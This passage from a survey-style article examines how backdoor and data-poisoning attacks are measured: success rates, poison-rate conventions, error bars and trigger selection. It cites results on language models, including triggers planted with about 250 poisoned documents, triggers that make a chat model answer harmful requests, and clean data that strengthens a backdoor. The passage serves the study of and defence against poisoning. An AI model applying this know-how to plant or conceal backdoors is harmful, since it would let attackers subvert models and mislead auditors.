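| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 97.27% | 1.54% |

The two attacks have similar ASRs on FCOS, but with BadDet at least 75% of the triggered objects carried both labels, since the ASR and the true detection rate add up to 175.39%. A car that stops for anything labelled as a pedestrian would still stop for a pedestrian with both labels. The true detection rate is the counterpart of robust accuracy, except that its sum with the ASR can exceed 100%. Zhao and colleagues don't specify in their definition of misclassification whether a frame with both labels counts as a success, so reporting a true detection rate as well would make their rates easier to interpret.

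For disappearance attacks, some papers report the fall in mAP on triggered images instead of an ASR. Dunnett and colleagues object that mAP also falls when the detector draws duplicate boxes, puts a box in the wrong place or confuses two classes, so a low mAP doesn't show that any object disappeared. They instead count the objects that the detector misses.

A disappearance rate also needs a check on objects without the trigger, because a detector that never reported people would have a disappearance rate of 100% for them. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) therefore require the model to keep its detection accuracy when the trigger is absent.

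The last choice is whether to count objects or images. *DETOUR* (2026) counts images. It scores a misclassification attack as a success if at least one box in the image gets the target class, but a disappearance attack only if the detector misses every object of the chosen class. Suppose each image contains four people with triggers, and the attack works on each person independently 90% of the time. Counting people gives an ASR of 90% for either attack, while counting images gives 99.99% ($1 - 0.1^4$) for misclassification and 65.6% ($0.9^4$) for disappearance.

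## Curves against the poison rate, and how precise they are

An ASR of 99% describes one network trained on one poisoned dataset. It doesn't show whether the attacker needed all of that poison or could have managed with a tenth of it. To find out, researchers train a new network at each of several poison rates, keeping the attack, the network design and the clean data fixed, and plot clean accuracy and ASR against the poison rate.

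For the "deer" attack, poison rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% mean altering 50, 500 and 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. A network trained without poison gives the leftmost point on both curves, so the ASR curve starts at the baseline rate, which can be well above zero. The lines between the points are guesses, since nobody trained a network at those rates.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

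Researchers give poison rates as shares of either the whole training set or one class, and sometimes use both in the same paper. In CIFAR-10, 500 images are 1% of the training set but 10% of the 5,000 images in one class. Turner and colleagues give most of their poison rates as shares of the target class, so their "1.5%" is 75 images. In an appendix they switch to shares of the whole training set, and the same 75 images become 0.15%. Nguyen and colleagues also count by class, so their "5%" is 250 images, rather than the 2,500 it would be as a share of the training set.

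Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, define the "poison rate" as a share of the target class and the "effective poisoning rate" as a share of all the training images. When classes differ in size, the ratio between the two rates depends on which class is the target. On a collection of flower photographs, a poison rate of 10% meant 67 images when the target was "sunflower" and 98 when it was "dandelion", or about 1.7% and 2.4% of the training set.

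The rate also depends on whether poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to them. Gu and colleagues make triggered copies of a share $p$ of the training images and add the copies to the set. The poisoned share of the finished set is then $p/(1+p)$, so a $p$ of 10% gives 9.1% and a $p$ of 100% gives 50%. In *Pmeta-TLA*, an attack on speech classifiers, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replace the originals, so their rate is the poisoned share of the finished set. Truong and colleagues replace images from the target class with their triggered copies and leave the originals of those copies in the set.

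With 500 triggered images, none of them originally deer, the three methods produce these training sets:

| Method | Training images | Images labelled "deer" | Real, untriggered deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the originals | 50,000 | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| Add copies | 50,500 | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| Replace target-class images | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

Whether triggered copies replace the original images or are added to them hardly matters at a 1% poison rate, but at high rates it can have a large effect on clean accuracy. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attacks had no apparent effect on accuracy until they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The network then misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent, which on CIFAR-10 would lower clean accuracy by roughly nine points. If they had added triggered copies and kept the originals, the network would still have seen 5,000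 ordinary examples of the class, and this failure would probably not have happened.

### The early curves

Gu and colleagues plotted two error rates for their digit recogniser against the poisoned share of the training data. As the share rose, the error on clean digits rose and the error on triggered digits (100% minus the ASR) fell. They note that the attack works even when "only" 10% of the images carry the trigger. That share is high by later standards, but their attacker runs the training and has little reason to keep it low. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images were enough for it to work.

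Chen and colleagues considered a different attacker, an insider who slips a few photographs into somebody else's dataset. They measured the attacker's effort as a number of images. In a training set of about 600,000 images, five poisoned images (0.0008%) were enough for the attack keyed to a single photograph, and about 50 (0.008%) were enough for an attack with a pattern. A count suits their threat model better than a percentage, because their attacker has no access to the training data and may not know how large it is.

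Turner and colleagues drew a separate curve for each of the ten target classes. An average would have hidden how much the attack's success depended on the target. They first tried a clean-label attack that only added the trigger to the images. Even with 25% of the class poisoned, or 1,250 images, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class. The network could classify those images without the trigger, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. After they altered the images to make them harder to classify, 75 poisoned images were enough to raise the ASR above 50% for half the classes.

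The accuracy curve needs as much care as the ASR curve. Truong and colleagues report that a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as they replaced more truck images with poisoned ones. But they measured accuracy on a validation set split off from the poisoned data, which presumably contains triggered images with the attacker's labels. If so, a triggered image that the network labels correctly counts as an error, and the curve mixes lost clean accuracy with failed attacks.

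Wu and colleagues plotted curves for networks that a defender had tried to repair, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set poisoned. Without a defence, ASR mostly rose with the poison rate. It also rose after most defences that filter out suspicious images, probably because they miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. But after four defences based on fine-tuning with clean images, ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the poison rate increased. Testing only at 10% would make these four defences look better than they are against an attacker who uses less poison.

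Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. They checked this on Turner and colleagues' attack. The network correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for fine-tuning at a poison rate of 5%, and 92% at a rate of 10%.

That attack is poorly suited to the check because it poisons only the target class, so poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set means poisoning every image in that class. Given Turner and colleagues' result, the network should then fail on nearly every clean image of the class, which would account for a drop of this size on its own. The explanation may still be right, but this is weak evidence that it holds for attacks that poison images from every class.

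### Counts instead of percentages

A percentage would be enough if an attack worked equally well on a large dataset and a small one with the same share of poison. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. They found no consistent trend across attacks, and the curves of two attacks crossed, so the size of the dataset determined which looked stronger. (Those two attacks aim at a single image and use no trigger.)

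The clearest evidence for counting poisoned samples rather than reporting their percentage comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The attack, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so on a percentage axis the two models would seem to differ twentyfold in how much poison they need.

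Larger models might learn from fewer examples, and more clean text might dilute the poison, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and found similar results. They tried only three numbers of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500), so the final results alone can't rule out that one model needed 110 and another 240. Results from during training give finer evidence. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes acquired the backdoor at about the same stage, after seeing the same number of those documents.

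For these curves, Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the average perplexity of the model's output, rather than an ASR. They counted a rise above 50 as a success, and the rises exceeded 200 by the end of training. Perplexity suits an attack that aims to produce gibberish, and measuring it requires no further training, but an average doesn't show the share of prompts on which the attack worked.

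Smaller experiments measured the attack's success as a rate. One attack made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger. ASR was the share of triggered outputs that switched, clean accuracy was the share of untriggered outputs that didn't, and "near-trigger accuracy" was the share of outputs that stayed in English after a similar but incorrect trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held in experiments that fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

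The number of poisoned examples isn't quite sufficient either. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch (the group of examples behind one update of the weights), the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged.

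### When clean data strengthens the attack

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data strengthens a backdoor, although the results above suggest that it weakens one or has no effect. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

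With the training set fixed at 30,000, the attack success rate was 0% without poison, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% again when all of them were. Extra training doesn't explain the effect, because a model trained only on the poison, for as many steps as the model trained on the largest mixture, still never answered in German.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the mechanism. The poison was 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, labelled 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. A network can fit these data by learning that the patch means 7 or that the shapes 0 to 4 mean 7. The second rule no longer fits once 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch are added. Adding them raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%, averaged over 20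 runs, although the attacker never poisoned those digits. Adding 9,000 more of the other digits lowered the share to 6.2%.

These percentages leave out the patched digits from 0 to 4, which the network almost always classified as 7 with or without the extra data. If it always did, the usual ASR over all nine non-target digits would have risen from about 61% to about 83% with the extra data. The increase would still be visible, but a reader would hardly guess from the 61% that, without the extra data, the backdoor had barely spread beyond the poisoned classes.

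Clarke and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple regression model. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to make the model attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. Without clean data, the last term in the denominator is large and $L$ is close to zero. With plenty of similar clean data, that term vanishes and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern, although their models were in a very different situation.

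The formula predicts the shapes of the curves better than their exact values. For a training set of fixed size with $q = 1$, it puts the peak at almost exactly 50% poison, but the measured peak was at 30% (its position varied when Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment). The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data, or why clean data starts to hurt the attack when the average batch contains less than one poisoned example.

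The usual CIFAR-10 curve would show little of this, because even at a poison rate of 1% there are 99 clean images for every poisoned one, from the same classes and in the same format. The result matters more when an attacker supplies much of a fine-tuning set, or when an auditor trains a model on one suspicious batch of data to test whether it is harmful. The auditor could measure an ASR near zero for data that would plant a working backdoor in the full mixture.

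### Trading one metric for the other

A researcher can also leave the poison rate off the plot and draw the two metrics against each other, as Pang and colleagues did with their trade-off curves. Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish traffic signs gives the numbers for another such curve. Each point is one value of $k$, the factor by which they strengthened the backdoor, and low robust accuracy is good for the attack:

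| Strength $k$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

Raising $k$ from 1 to 100 lowers clean accuracy by 15.5 points and robust accuracy by 30.8 points. The first step is the most efficient for the attacker, lowering robust accuracy by 11.9 points and clean accuracy by only 3.6. Beyond $k = 50$, the two accuracies fall by almost the same amount, so the network is mostly getting worse at reading signs in general. A user who required 70% accuracy on clean signs would accept the network with $k = 10$ and reject every one with a larger $k$.

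Gu and colleagues single out $k = 20$, where they say a 3% drop in clean accuracy comes with a drop of more than 25% on triggered signs. The drop on triggered signs fits a comparison with the clean Swedish network, which scored 70.2% on them. Both drops need the same baseline to describe a trade-off, and the clean network scored 72.7% on ordinary signs, so the drop in clean accuracy should be 4.4 points. Measured from $k = 1$, it would be 6.6 points.

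### The lowest rate that works

Curves take up space, so papers often reduce them to one number, such as the lowest poison rate that reaches an ASR of 90%. Chen and colleagues' summary, around 50 images for a rate above 90%, is of this kind. It answers the attacker's practical question, but it can exaggerate small differences. Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of choosing which images of the target class to poison. They used pretrained networks to find images unlike the rest of their class. These are the ASRs for a corner patch with correct labels on CIFAR-10:

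| How the attacker chose the images | 5% of the class | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.81% | 45.01% | 78.28% |
| With a self-supervised network | 86.24% | 91.68% | 98.84% |
| With a supervised network | 90.01% | 92.14% | 99.26% |

The 90% rule exaggerates the gap between the supervised and self-supervised networks. It makes the supervised network look twice as efficient, since it needs 5% of the class rather than 10%. At 5%, though, the supervised network's ASR is 90.01%, which passes the threshold by about one test image in 9,000, and the self-supervised network's ASR is less than four points lower. The rule gives no figure for random choice, which never reaches 90% in this range, even though its ASR climbs to 78.28%.

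The answer can only be one of the rates that somebody tested. With Wu and colleagues' five rates, an attack that succeeds at 5% and fails at 1% might need anything between 500 and 2,500 poisoned images. The summary also relies on the ASR staying above the threshold as the poison rate rises, which it does not do for the fine-tuned networks or for Clarke and colleagues' mixtures. It leaves out clean accuracy.

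The trigger used in testing can also change the threshold poison rate. Whenever Turner and colleagues' faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the fully visible version raised it to essentially 100%. With the visible trigger, the threshold would be much lower, although the trained networks are the same.

### The error from a limited test set

A test set is a sample, so any rate measured on it has some error. If a network has a true success rate $p$ and the test uses $n$ independent inputs, the standard error is

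$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice one puts in the measured rate for $p$. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. Some typical values:

| Measurement | Rate | Inputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 10,000 | 0.24 points |
| ASR over nine classes | 99% | 9,000 | 0.10 points |
| Baseline for dogs labelled as cats | 6.1% | 1,000 | 0.76 points |
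| ASR on one source class | 50% | 1,000 | 1.58 points |
| Accuracy on one Tiny ImageNet class | 70% | 50 | 6.5 points |

The clean accuracy of 93.65% therefore indicates a value between about 93.2% and 94.1%, and the baseline of 6.1% indicates one between 4.6% and 7.6%. Reporting a second decimal for either is harmless but adds no real information.

The formula fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If none of $n$ inputs succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd for a small test. A better rule in that case is that the true rate is probably below $3/n$, which is about 0.03% for 9,000 images and 3% for 100.

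Comparing two networks on the same $n$ images requires a different calculation, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{d}/n$, where $d$ is the number of images that only one of the networks gets right. If $d$ were 400 for a clean and a backdoored network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points, and a clean accuracy drop of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance.

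### What changes when somebody trains the network again

The standard error accounts only for the choice of test images. The ASR can change by much more if a researcher trains again with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Suppose ASRs vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 90%. The average of five runs then has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2 points. The 9,000 test images contribute only about 0.3 points, so a larger test set would barely reduce the error.

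For each trial in their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly picked one of ten pretrained networks, a target image, a class to poison and the images to poison, then trained and recorded whether the attack worked. In 100 trials with roughly the original papers' settings, an earlier version of Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 86.00 ± 3.47% of the time and a hidden-trigger attack 69.00 ± 4.62%. The margins are one standard error, calculated over trials rather than test images.

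The difference of 17 points is almost three times its standard error. With ten trials per attack, the number the hidden-trigger paper used on CIFAR-10, the standard error for that attack alone would have been about 15 points. But a success rate over trials can't distinguish a backdoor that always works in 86% of networks from one that works on 86% of images in every network. Testing each network on many triggered images would show which is the case.

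The settings mattered far more than either margin. The two original set-ups differed in network, patch size and amount of poison, so even a clear gap between 86% and 69% doesn't show which attack is stronger. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran both under common rules, training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the success rates were 1.00% and 2.67%. The first attack had also used 500 poisoned images in its original setting, so its 86% and 1% results would appear at the same poison rate on a plot.

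The common rules included fainter changes to the images and the random crops and flips that most people use in training. Turner and colleagues had found that these make a trigger in a single corner almost useless. A success rate of 1% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A network that is wrong on 6.35% of images, with its errors spread evenly over nine labels, outputs any particular wrong label 0.7% of the time.

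The ASR also varies with the choice of images to poison. Wu and colleagues write that repeating an attack with a new random selection often changes the ASR a great deal. In their comparison of selection methods, the choice of method made a clear difference at a poison rate of 1% but little at 10%. In Nguyen and colleagues' results above, poisoning 250 images gave an ASR of 30.81% or 90.01%, depending on which images the attacker picked. A curve is therefore least certain at low poison rates, which are the rates attackers care about most.

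Error bars mean different things in different papers. For the models they trained from scratch, Souly and colleagues show the average of three seeds with a band from the lowest to the highest. If the runs are independent, a fourth run has a 50% chance of falling outside that band. For fine-tuning, they plot each of five runs and highlight the median, which can be high even if the attack failed in two of them. Truong and colleagues report results such as 0.58 ± 0.18 without saying what the ± represents.

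### Reporting the best trigger

Truong and colleagues also show how much the ASR depends on the trigger and the target class. They poisoned 10% of the target class with each of four triggers and averaged the ASR over all possible targets. For one network on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 74% for a black square in a fixed place, 63% for a faint wave pattern, 53% for a square in a random place and 6% for a pattern computed from the dataset. The average across the four triggers is 49%, but a paper that reported only the fixed square would give 74%.

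The best trigger also changes with the task. With a ResNet-50, the wave pattern had the highest ASR on CIFAR-10, at 90%, but reached only 24% on the flower photographs, where the fixed square scored 75%. The choice of target class had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on ASR, so picking a favourable target can also make an attack look stronger than it is.

Reporting the best of several triggers is reasonable, since an attacker can choose which one to use, but its measured ASR tends to be too high because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. If five triggers were equally good and their measured ASRs varied with a standard deviation of 9.5 points (as one of Lee and colleagues' attacks on code classifiers did between runs), the highest of the five would be 11 points too high on average. Training new networks with the winning trigger, and reporting only their results,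 removes this bias.

Scoring an attack at its best moment in training has a similar effect. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data raised the rate of harmful answers under a trigger prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but these figures use each run's highest rate during training. An attacker who only supplies data can't decide when the victim stops training, so the rate at the end is the better estimate of the danger.
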